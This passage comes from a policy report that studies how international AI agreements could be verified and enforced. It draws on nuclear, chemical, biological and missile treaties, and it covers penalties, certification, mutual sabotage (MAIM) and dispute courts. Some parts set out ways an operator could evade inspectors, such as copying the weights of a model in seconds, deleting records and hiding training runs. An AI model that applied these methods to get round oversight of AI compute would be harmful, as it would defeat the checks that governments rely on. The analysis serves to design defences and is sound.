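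Even this kind of accounting has limits. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the 80 kg margin of error could hide the loss of ten significant quantities. The IAEA also warns that a state might falsify records, borrow material from another site during an inspection, or replace fuel with dummies. American prosecutors allege that chip smugglers used a similar trick to pass Supermicro's audit.

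### What inspectors missed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Annual inspections, which covered only what Iraq had declared, had almost completely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

The IAEA responded by using satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. In 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts this voluntary agreement reports on its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones. By March 2023, 141 states had protocols in force, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*.

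The IAEA now separates the finding that a state has not diverted its declared nuclear material from the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It draws the broader conclusion only if the state also has an Additional Protocol and inspectors find no sign of undeclared activity. An AI agency could likewise report separately on a country's declared data centres and on the country as a whole.

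States can still negotiate weaker terms. In November 2026, the IAEA's board approved inspection rules for a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Saudi Arabia has not signed an Additional Protocol. Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* reports that inspectors can visit any part of a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. These notice periods match those in the Additional Protocol, but the Saudi rules give no access to undeclared sites, the weakness Iraq exploited. American lawmakers have not yet approved the deal.

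The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). The American Additional Protocol also lets the government exclude activities with direct national security significance (*U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*). A source quoted by Hirsch (2004) says American participation helped persuade other states to accept the protocol. But an AI agreement with the same exemptions would leave out much of the frontier development it was supposed to monitor.

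### Iran's unverified uranium

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. Then Israel and the United States bombed several of the sites, and Iran stopped letting inspectors into them. In November 2026, the agency still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or find another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

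If all the highly enriched uranium is 60% uranium-235, the stockpile contains

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported a warning from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into bomb components in one to three weeks. By November, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

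The IAEA calls this a "loss of continuity of knowledge", meaning that inspectors no longer have an unbroken record of where the material has been. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June that year, but the bombing began that day, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Interfax reported that satellite images show regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium, but the images can't establish whether the vehicles moved any of it.

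Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. It also objected when the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, arguing that the reward could encourage inspectors to spy. A government considering AI inspections might have similar worries, since a detailed list of its data centres could help an enemy attack them.

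A gap in monitoring would be harder to repair for model weights than for uranium. If inspectors return to Iran, they can measure the remaining uranium and calculate how much is missing. Inspectors could similarly recount chips. But if monitoring of a model's weights lapsed for an hour, inspectors might never learn whether someone had copied them.

### An "IAEA for AI", mechanism by mechanism

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The IAEA is a popular model, but most analyses also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and governments disagree more about the risks of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

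Comparing whole institutions can make it hard to see which of their methods would work. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) instead examined 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Three of her feasibility ratings appear in the table. The other judgements there follow from the evidence on chips, data centres and models in earlier sections.

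| IAEA mechanism | AI equivalent | How well it would transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory lists | Lists of chips, servers and networking equipment | Krawec rates feasibility as low for now, because no international body can demand the lists |
| Material balance | Chips produced, moved, destroyed and found | Possible for chips, but with large errors; impossible for weights |
| Significant quantities | Thresholds for training compute | Useful for a limited time, because better training methods reduce the amount needed |
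| Seals and cameras | Seals on unused chips and cameras in data centres | Good for checking that chips stay switched off; weak for checking what they compute |
| Environmental sampling | No known equivalent | Training leaves no distinctive material for inspectors to collect |
| Short-notice visits | Visits to declared or suspected data centres | Possible with consent, but operators can delete records quickly |
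| Database of public information | A shared record of model releases, research and chip shipments | Krawec rates feasibility as high, because researchers could build it without official permission |
| Voluntary reports | Extra disclosures by developers | Krawec rates feasibility as medium, because some companies already publish such information |

Monitoring public information is among the easiest tools to copy, but it provides limited evidence. The IAEA collects news, research papers and other public material in a database twice a day, and analysts use it to check what governments declare. A similar database for AI could help inspectors notice an unexplained chip shipment or a contradiction in a company's statements. It would be much less likely to reveal a project that nobody had mentioned in public.

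Thresholds are less stable for AI than for nuclear material. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but an AI agency would have to revise its compute threshold often, and its members might disagree each time.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's accountability depends on physical measurements, such as counting centrifuges and detecting traces of nuclear material. An AI agency without comparable evidence would have the IAEA's structure but not the basis for its findings. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, went further in October 2026, telling Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive AI ban is practically impossible.

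In a 2023 paper that Hatz discusses, Mauricio Baker argues more optimistically that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on chips and developed the methods early. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help much with copied weights. An agency modelled on the IAEA might therefore be useful for monitoring large new training runs but give much weaker assurance about existing models.

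The draft AI treaty applies the most extreme form of this approach. Its inspectors would continuously check how declared chips were being used. If their methods couldn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, as Koopmanschap and Barten also propose. This relies on what seals and cameras do well, but it would place a heavy burden on legitimate users whenever monitoring was inadequate.

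### How chemical inspectors handle secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. Its members declare their weapons and relevant industrial plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. Members have declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States finished destroying the last known declared stockpile in 2023.

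Routine inspections also cover private industry, because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. The convention lists the most relevant chemicals in three schedules, and companies must declare plants that handle more than set quantities of them. Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals, because a state might be able to convert these plants to weapons production. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year in 2024 and 2025, including 130 at these plants.

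*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares controlling AI chips to controlling weapons ingredients. In both cases, inspectors can follow an input instead of searching for every finished product. But making a weapon uses up the ingredients, while the same chips can train one model after another, so inspectors would have to monitor chips throughout their working lives.

The convention's managed-access rules let a host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. According to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains listed substances or their breakdown products. It may also let inspectors choose some sensitive buildings to enter instead of opening all of them.

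The host must still answer the inspectors' concerns. If it covers a machine, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the machine isn't part of a violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover. It can't use national security as an excuse to conceal banned activity.

An AI agreement could adapt several of these rules. Inspectors might choose server racks at random, and a protected computer could report only whether a model passed a test, much as a chemical analysis reports only whether a banned substance is present. But letting a data centre's operator log off its computers during an inspection would remove much of the evidence. The agreement would need to give the operator a narrower right, such as keeping unrelated files encrypted while an agreed program checked the rest.

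### The inspection nobody has requested

If one OPCW member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of a site, even one the other state never declared. The accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). To reduce suspicions of bias, the inspection team can't include citizens of either state.

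The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can then dispute the boundaries of the site, but it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival at the border. The state records vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors get there and take over the monitoring. The inspectors may not search people leaving the site.

This timetable would be far too slow for model weights. A one-terabyte model could leave a data centre over a 100-gigabit connection in 80 seconds, and an employee might carry it out on a drive. An AI agreement would need to require that logs be preserved and network traffic recorded before anyone announced an inspection. Chips would be easier to secure, because moving thousands of them takes time and leaves physical evidence.

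OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members had instead asked for special missions in places such as Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The OPCW notes that negotiators designed challenge inspections for a different political and security environment.

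Other likely reasons are political. Requesting a challenge inspection means publicly accusing another government of cheating, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify the request. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim innocence even if it removed the evidence before they arrived. The accused might also respond with its own request. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

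Short-notice inspections also face practical obstacles. As of May 2025, 51 members hadn't told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 hadn't provided records of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. These details would matter when inspectors have only hours to act. An AI agreement could reduce the political and practical problems by scheduling some short-notice inspections every year, whether or not anyone had made an accusation.

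### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But its declaration was incomplete, and its government continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, as Wasil and colleagues report, but this didn't get Syria to disclose the rest of its programme.

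Inspectors gained much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In March 2026, UN official Adedeji Ebo told the Security Council that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Over the previous year, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and collected more than 6,000 documents.

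OPCW (2026) describes a visit that January to a military base holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. The new government was cooperating, but inspectors had still waited until it could guarantee their safety.

Syria's original declaration was incomplete, but it still led to the destruction of a large stockpile. An incomplete AI declaration could also be useful if it placed most of a country's advanced chips under monitoring. Finding the rest could be much harder. In Syria, a change of government did more to expose the undeclared programme than years of pressure had.

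### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection agency. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on subjects such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. In 2024, the convention's support office had three full-time staff, according to Wasil and colleagues.

Inspectors would learn little from counting biological material, because someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. The same equipment can produce either vaccines or weapons, and a small laboratory can do dangerous work. When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections, and many governments thought biological weapons had limited military value.

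The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its scale mainly from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989, about 16 years after the programme began. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on whistleblowers. If each employee had even a 1% chance of exposing the programme each year, independently of the others, it would almost certainly have become public within months. But the Soviet government could monitor its staff, limit what they knew and stop them from leaving the country.

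Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections. Experts began studying possible methods in 1991, and negotiators later drafted a protocol that included declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001. Donald Mahley, the American ambassador, argued that a cheater could still hide important work in facilities it had no duty to declare. American officials also worried that inspections would expose companies' confidential information.

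Addressing one of these objections makes the other worse, because more intrusive inspections would make cheating harder but reveal more secrets. AI negotiators face the same problem, although confidential computing might let them verify some facts about a model without revealing its weights. Biological inspectors have no equally general way to examine a laboratory without seeing its work.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to the issue after a 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including compliance and verification. The group hadn't agreed on an inspection system by the end of 2025. That September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to develop an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. Software might help analyse declarations, but it couldn't give inspectors access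 to a hidden laboratory.

AI most resembles biology once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can copy them, and a group with 100 chips in a small building might be able to give the model a dangerous ability. Much of the knowledge needed to do this also has legitimate uses. Training a new frontier model is different because it requires thousands of advanced chips, which have no close equivalent in biology.

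### Rivals who counted each other's missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of each other's missiles in a 1987 treaty, and later agreements extended these inspections. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, each side declared its long-range nuclear missiles, launchers and bombers. Inspectors could visit declared bases and certain suspected sites at short notice. They also stayed permanently at some missile factories and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

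Each side also watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. They protected some secrets during inspections, for example by covering warheads while inspectors counted them. New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the permanent factory inspections but allowed up to 18 site visits a year. Because each side had a regular quota, it could inspect without publicly accusing the other of cheating.

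New START depended on the relationship between the United States and Russia. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in early 2026 without renewal, according to Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could use the same methods, including reciprocal visits and annual quotas. Inspectors might also count servers as they leave a factory. But an AI chip looks the same whether it is running a permitted service or training a forbidden model. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the 1987 treaty shows that agreements are easier to verify when permitted and forbidden systems look different.

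### A control list without inspectors

The Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated exports of weapons and dual-use technology since 1996. Its members agree on lists of goods to control and exchange information about some sales and refused licences. Each government decides for itself which exports to approve. The arrangement has no international inspectors, and members don't have to admit foreign officials, so their secrets are relatively safe.

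Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a change to the lists. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has used this power to hold up updates since invading Ukraine, and other members have introduced controls outside the arrangement. Expelling Russia would be difficult because the arrangement has no formal procedure for it and some members would object.

The Wassenaar Arrangement could help governments agree on definitions of controlled chips and recognise suspicious orders. It couldn't show where a chip went after export, what the chip was computing or whether a member was enforcing its own rules. China isn't a member, which further limits the arrangement's usefulness for AI. Governments that wanted stronger evidence would need the inspections and chip records discussed earlier.

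### Countable objects, slow breakout and great-power support

These cases may suggest that arms control works when inspectors can count the dangerous objects, cheating takes a long time and the great powers support the rules. START had all these advantages for years. The Biological Weapons Convention had nothing useful to count, and its members failed to detect the largest known violation.

The other cases complicate this explanation. Nuclear material can be counted, but inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared programme and later lost track of Iran's uranium. A country with a modern chemical industry could probably make chemical weapons fairly quickly, yet most states that declared stockpiles destroyed them. The Soviet Union officially supported the biological weapons treaty while violating it. START inspections ended even though missiles were as easy to count as before.

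The cases are also too few to separate these causes. Governments tend to negotiate detailed inspections for objects they already know how to inspect, which makes those methods look more successful than they might be elsewhere. A regime can also improve after a failure, as the IAEA did after its failure in Iraq, so an imperfect first AI agreement could still be useful, provided governments could revise it before a violation caused irreversible harm.

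Chips most closely match the successful cases because inspectors can count them and new chip factories take years to build. But a state could break a rule on training without new chips by switching existing ones from inference. Under the assumptions used for the 15 MW hidden site, a data centre with the power of Colossus 2 could complete 10^26 operations in about 4.6 days, close to the 108 hours that a host may keep chemical inspectors waiting. An agreement on training would therefore need continuous monitoring, because occasional visits could miss an entire run.

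Inspectors have less to count in a training run. They can estimate the number of operations from declarations, energy use and network traffic, but the run may leave little physical evidence. Breakout could take days at a large declared site or many months at a small hidden one.

Model weights can't be counted reliably, and breakout would be fast, because one copy can become thousands in a short time. The United States and China may still support controls with a narrower goal, since both have reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The nuclear precedent suggests a limit to that support. One of the works Hatz reviews argues that the Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international nuclear control because it seemed to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both powers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more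 countries from getting the bomb.

| Regime | What inspectors or members count | Who inspects | How it protects secrets | What it caught or missed | What AI shares | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material, in significant quantities | International inspectors | Confidential declarations; limited access in nuclear powers | Tracked declared material; missed Iraq's programme; lost track of Iran's uranium | Countable chips and few advanced factories | A stable danger threshold, physical traces, and weights that can't be copied |
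| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, listed chemicals and plants | International inspectors | Managed access | Verified destruction of declared stockpiles; Syria hid part of its programme | Civilian industry and commercial secrets | Evidence that survives days of delay |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No agreed quantity; members report on laboratories and outbreaks | Nobody | Members choose what to reveal | Missed Biopreparat | Small facilities, dual-use knowledge and easy copying | Little: published weights are a close match, though frontier training needs more equipment |
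| START treaties | Missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads | Each side's own inspectors | Covered warheads and agreed procedures | Verified declared forces for years; inspections ended when relations worsened | Two leading rivals and large sites | Forbidden systems that look different from permitted ones |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Listed exports and refused licences | Nobody | National control of information | Coordinated export lists; Russia blocked updates | Trade in specialised chips | Chinese membership and checks after export |

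## What would happen to a company or country that broke the rules?

Detecting a violation deters cheating only if the cheater expects to lose something as a result. Let *G* be what a party gains from undetected cheating, *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *p* the probability that they do. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

If complying is worth zero, the party does at least as well by complying when

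*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a cheater gains 3 units if undetected and faces a penalty of 1 unit if caught. To deter cheating, inspectors must have at least a 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% chance of catching the cheater. If the penalty is 9 units, a 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25% chance is enough.

Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker monitoring, but only if governments impose them. Suppose governments punished only half of detected violations and let the other cheaters keep their gains. With the 9-unit penalty, inspectors would then need a 50% chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating. With the 1-unit penalty they would need 150%, so no amount of monitoring would be enough.

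The formula also assumes that a cheater loses its gain when inspectors catch it. A company that has to withdraw a model loses its future sales, but a state that has used a forbidden model to find software flaws keeps the list of flaws. If the cheater keeps its gain, the condition becomes *p* ≥ *G*/*L*. The 9-unit penalty then requires a 33% chance of detection, and the 1-unit penalty can't deter cheating at all. Nobody knows these values exactly, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake may consider the gain larger than any penalty.

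### Responding in time

Inspectors must detect a violation and governments must stop it before the cheater secures an irreversible gain. The hidden 15 MW site described earlier would need about 290 days to complete 10^26 operations. If inspectors found it after 200 days, governments would have about 90 days to shut it down, so a 60-day response would be fast enough but a 120-day response would not.

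A site the size of Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about 4.6 days, so governments would have to agree on the response before any violation. Late punishment might still deter later violations. But if the forbidden model gave a state an overwhelming military advantage, that state might be able to resist punishment altogether.

### Who controls each penalty

| Response | Who controls it | Against a company | Against a small state | Against a great power |
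|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and market exclusion | Regulators where the company sells | Strong if it needs the market | Indirect, through its companies | Weak, because it has a large home market |
| Withdrawal of certification | A certifying body and the governments that act on its decisions | Strong if regulators or customers require a certificate | Strong if its main trading partners take part | Weak unless most large markets take part |
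| Denial of chips and cloud services | Supplier countries and a few companies | Strong | Strong against new projects | Partial, and weaker if it makes its own chips |
| Collective sanctions | A group of governments | Strong | Strong | Costly for both sides |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | The Council, where five states have vetoes | Rarely relevant | Possible if no permanent member protects it | A veto would block action |
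| Permitted withdrawal by other parties | Each of the other parties | Little effect | Little effect | Probably the most credible peaceful threat |
| Sabotage or force | States with the necessary weapons or hackers | Out of proportion | Possible, with a risk of war | Could start a major war |

For a company, losing a market can matter more than a fine. Suppose an unlawful release would earn a developer €1 billion if undetected and nothing if caught. The €600 million AI Act fine calculated earlier would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 62.5%. If the developer also stood to lose European business worth €3 billion, a 22% chance would be enough. But excluding the developer would also take a useful product away from European customers, so it may doubt that regulators would go through with it.

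A small state that imports its chips is vulnerable to an export ban, though the chips it already has would keep working. Suppliers can cut off rented computing much faster. Referral to the Security Council would probably be slow, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls the process highly politicised. The United States and China could each veto action against themselves or an ally.

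If one great power broke the rules, the main peaceful penalty would be that the other could stop following them too. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty allows the other party to suspend or end it. A state tempted to train a forbidden model would have to consider that its rival could then do the same. This threat is weaker if the cheater expects to stay ahead anyway, and carrying it out could also end the inspections. A treaty could allow a smaller response, such as letting the other side do one training run as large as the one the cheater hid.

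### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose making market access depend on compliance. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws met them and whose regulators enforced them. Its standards might require licences for training models above 10^24 operations and for running data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

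National regulators would inspect their own companies, which would keep most technical secrets within the country. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Suppose a country earns 10 units from AI exports and would spend 2 to meet the standards. If members buy 10% of its exports, staying uncertified costs it only 1 unit, so it has no commercial reason to join. If they buy 60%, staying out costs it 6 units, more than the 2 it would spend to comply. A few large markets could therefore start the system and attract others, as GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests.

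Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would address this by requiring members to write the trade restrictions into their own laws as a condition of certification. A government that wanted to spare a violator would then have to change the rules or risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that this version would be harder to negotiate, and that if one important market left, others could follow.

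The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a state could move a forbidden project into its armed forces. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a manufacturer had used an uncertified model to design a car. And if the United States refused to take part, members would have to give up American models or exempt a country that has many of the leading developers.

### Has conditional access changed behaviour elsewhere?

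Aviation offers some encouraging examples. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries but leaves penalties to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country falls short of international standards, it can restrict that country's airlines, usually by blocking new routes. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India hired more inspectors. Mexico lost its top rating in 2021 and regained it in 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand took almost ten years to regain its rating.

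These cases suggest that governments will reform to regain access to a valuable market, although India and Mexico might have improved their oversight anyway. Some countries need help more than punishment. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. AI regulators in smaller countries may need similar help.

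The evidence from finance is harder to interpret. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "blacklist". The FATF imposes no official penalty on grey-listed countries, but U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) concludes that grey-listing has driven successful reforms.

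Researchers disagree about why. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors may restrict money to listed countries, which gives governments a reason to comply. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* summarises three studies that support her:

- One linked grey-listing to a fall of up to 10% in payments from abroad.
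- Another found a fall of about 16% in banks' cross-border liabilities.
- The third estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

However, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) describe the evidence for market pressure as mixed in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* points out that banks may also react while the FATF is still evaluating a country, which makes the effect of the listing itself hard to isolate. Governments may be responding to embarrassment, or to losses they fear but never suffer. Either reaction could help an AI list work, but its creators shouldn't count on investors to punish violators.

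The FATF has also been cautious with Russia, a great power. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put the country on either list that year.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for trade restrictions on outsiders. Members stopped buying the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. South Korea, a major exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the restrictions. Every UN member eventually joined.

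Besides the trade measures, it helped that manufacturers found substitutes and that richer countries paid much of the cost of switching in poorer ones. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, other members restricted its exports of the chemicals but also helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. An AI agreement might likewise work better if it gave compliant countries access to chips or models as well as threatening to withdraw that access from those that broke the rules.

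The Montreal Protocol's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. They decided in 1993 that such a ban was impractical. A ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would raise the same problem, because the finished product might contain no trace of the model.

### What the San Francisco Declaration could offer

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the security of AI supply chains. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025.

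In the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials and knowledge needed for AI supply chains. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks and energy systems. The signatories also plan five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation and another on security and resilience.

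The coalition could eventually give an AI agreement considerable leverage. Japan and South Korea make important chip components and materials, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates host data centres that foreign companies use. If these countries coordinated their export rules, a violator would find it harder to replace American chips with supplies from elsewhere.

The coalition still lacks some important suppliers. The signatories did not include Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Netherlands and the European Commission had joined Pax Silica in June, according to CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that both were expected to sign the declaration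 the following week, along with Germany and Sweden.

The signatories have not agreed on any safety standard for AI models. The declaration does not give anyone the right to inspect developers, set penalties or create a body to settle disputes. It is meant to protect the participants' technology from theft, misuse and hostile control, so a signatory could release an untested model without breaking any commitment in the text.

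Using the coalition to enforce safety rules could also make China less willing to accept them. After the signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groups in AI, according to VOA. China would have more reason to cooperate if the supplier countries promised to lift restrictions when it complied.

### Would states sabotage each other's projects?

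Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could deter each other without relying on trade. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that expected a rival to build it first might fear losing the ability to defend itself, which would give it a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If each side expected such an attack, neither would gain by racing ahead. The attacker could begin covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that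 treaties would hold without some threat of force.

Unlike a fine, sabotage can remove the gain from cheating. But rivals must be able to observe AI progress and interrupt it before anyone develops a smarter-than-human system, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies as a central assumption. Rivals might not notice a decisive improvement in training methods at an existing data centre until it was too late.

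Deterrence could become more dangerous if states learned to protect their projects from spies and hackers. Only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers that dangerously unstable. A government might also attack because it had misread a rival's progress. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that mutual sabotage has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. It predicts miscalculation and conflict instead of a stable standoff.

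AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the attempt to build superintelligence itself creates much of the tension. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so those rivals would have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. This is a good reason to expect such threats, but it doesn't show that they would keep the peace.

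An attack on a data centre could end inspections, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did, and still leave copies of the model's weights elsewhere. An attack would also be out of proportion to most violations of a safety standard. Few developers would believe that a foreign government would bomb a data centre over a late test report, so the standard would still need milder penalties for routine violations.

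### Who would judge a disputed finding?

Even accurate monitoring can produce more false accusations than true ones. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 operators, ten of whom are cheating. If they flag 90% of the cheaters and wrongly flag 2% of the honest operators, they will accuse nine cheaters and about 20 honest operators. Someone therefore has to examine the evidence before governments impose serious penalties.

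A company can usually challenge a regulator in court, as developers can under the AI Act. No general court exists that all countries must obey, so an agreement between them would have to specify who settles disputes.

In an agreement between two countries, each could judge whether the other had complied, and a joint commission could discuss complaints. The United States and Russia used this approach for their missile treaties. It protects both countries from a hostile outside judge, but neither can force the other to accept a finding that it broke the rules.

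A council of member governments could vote on whether the rules had been broken. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding but couldn't veto it, because the board decides by majority. However, governments that reject a finding are unlikely to help punish the violator. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the board of their proposed organisation for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. This would probably give the United States and China seats, so the rules should stop a government from voting on its own case.

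Independent experts could be less partisan. At the World Trade Organization, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it or one side appeals. But the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body, which became unable to hear new cases in December 2019. A losing country could then stall a ruling by appealing. An AI agreement would need a way to fill vacant seats without every government's approval.

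A workable compromise might have experts establish the facts by a fixed deadline. An agreed penalty would then apply unless a large majority of governments voted to stop it. The experts would need to check any secret intelligence behind an accusation. The IAEA checks such material itself and limits access to a few staff, according to Trager and colleagues. The accused government should also see enough of the evidence to answer it.

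Even a 30-day deadline would be too long for a training run that could finish in five days. The operator would therefore have to pause the disputed work while the experts investigated, and inspectors would have to confirm that the chips stayed off. An honest operator could lose a lot of money during the pause, so the agreement could require the accuser to pay compensation if the accusation proved false. This would also discourage governments from using accusations to delay a competitor.

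## Would governments agree to be monitored?

Spies and export controls can work without a government's consent, but inspectors can't enter a data centre unless the host state lets them in. A government would probably have to believe four things before agreeing:

- The danger threatens its own country as well as others.
- Its rivals will match its restraint.
- Inspections won't give away its secrets or its technical lead.
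- The rules won't lock it into second place.

A small model shows how beliefs about danger and restraint interact. Suppose a government values restraint by both sides at 4 units and holding back alone at 0. Racing is worth 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if both race. If *q* is the probability that the rival will match its restraint, the government does at least as well by holding back when

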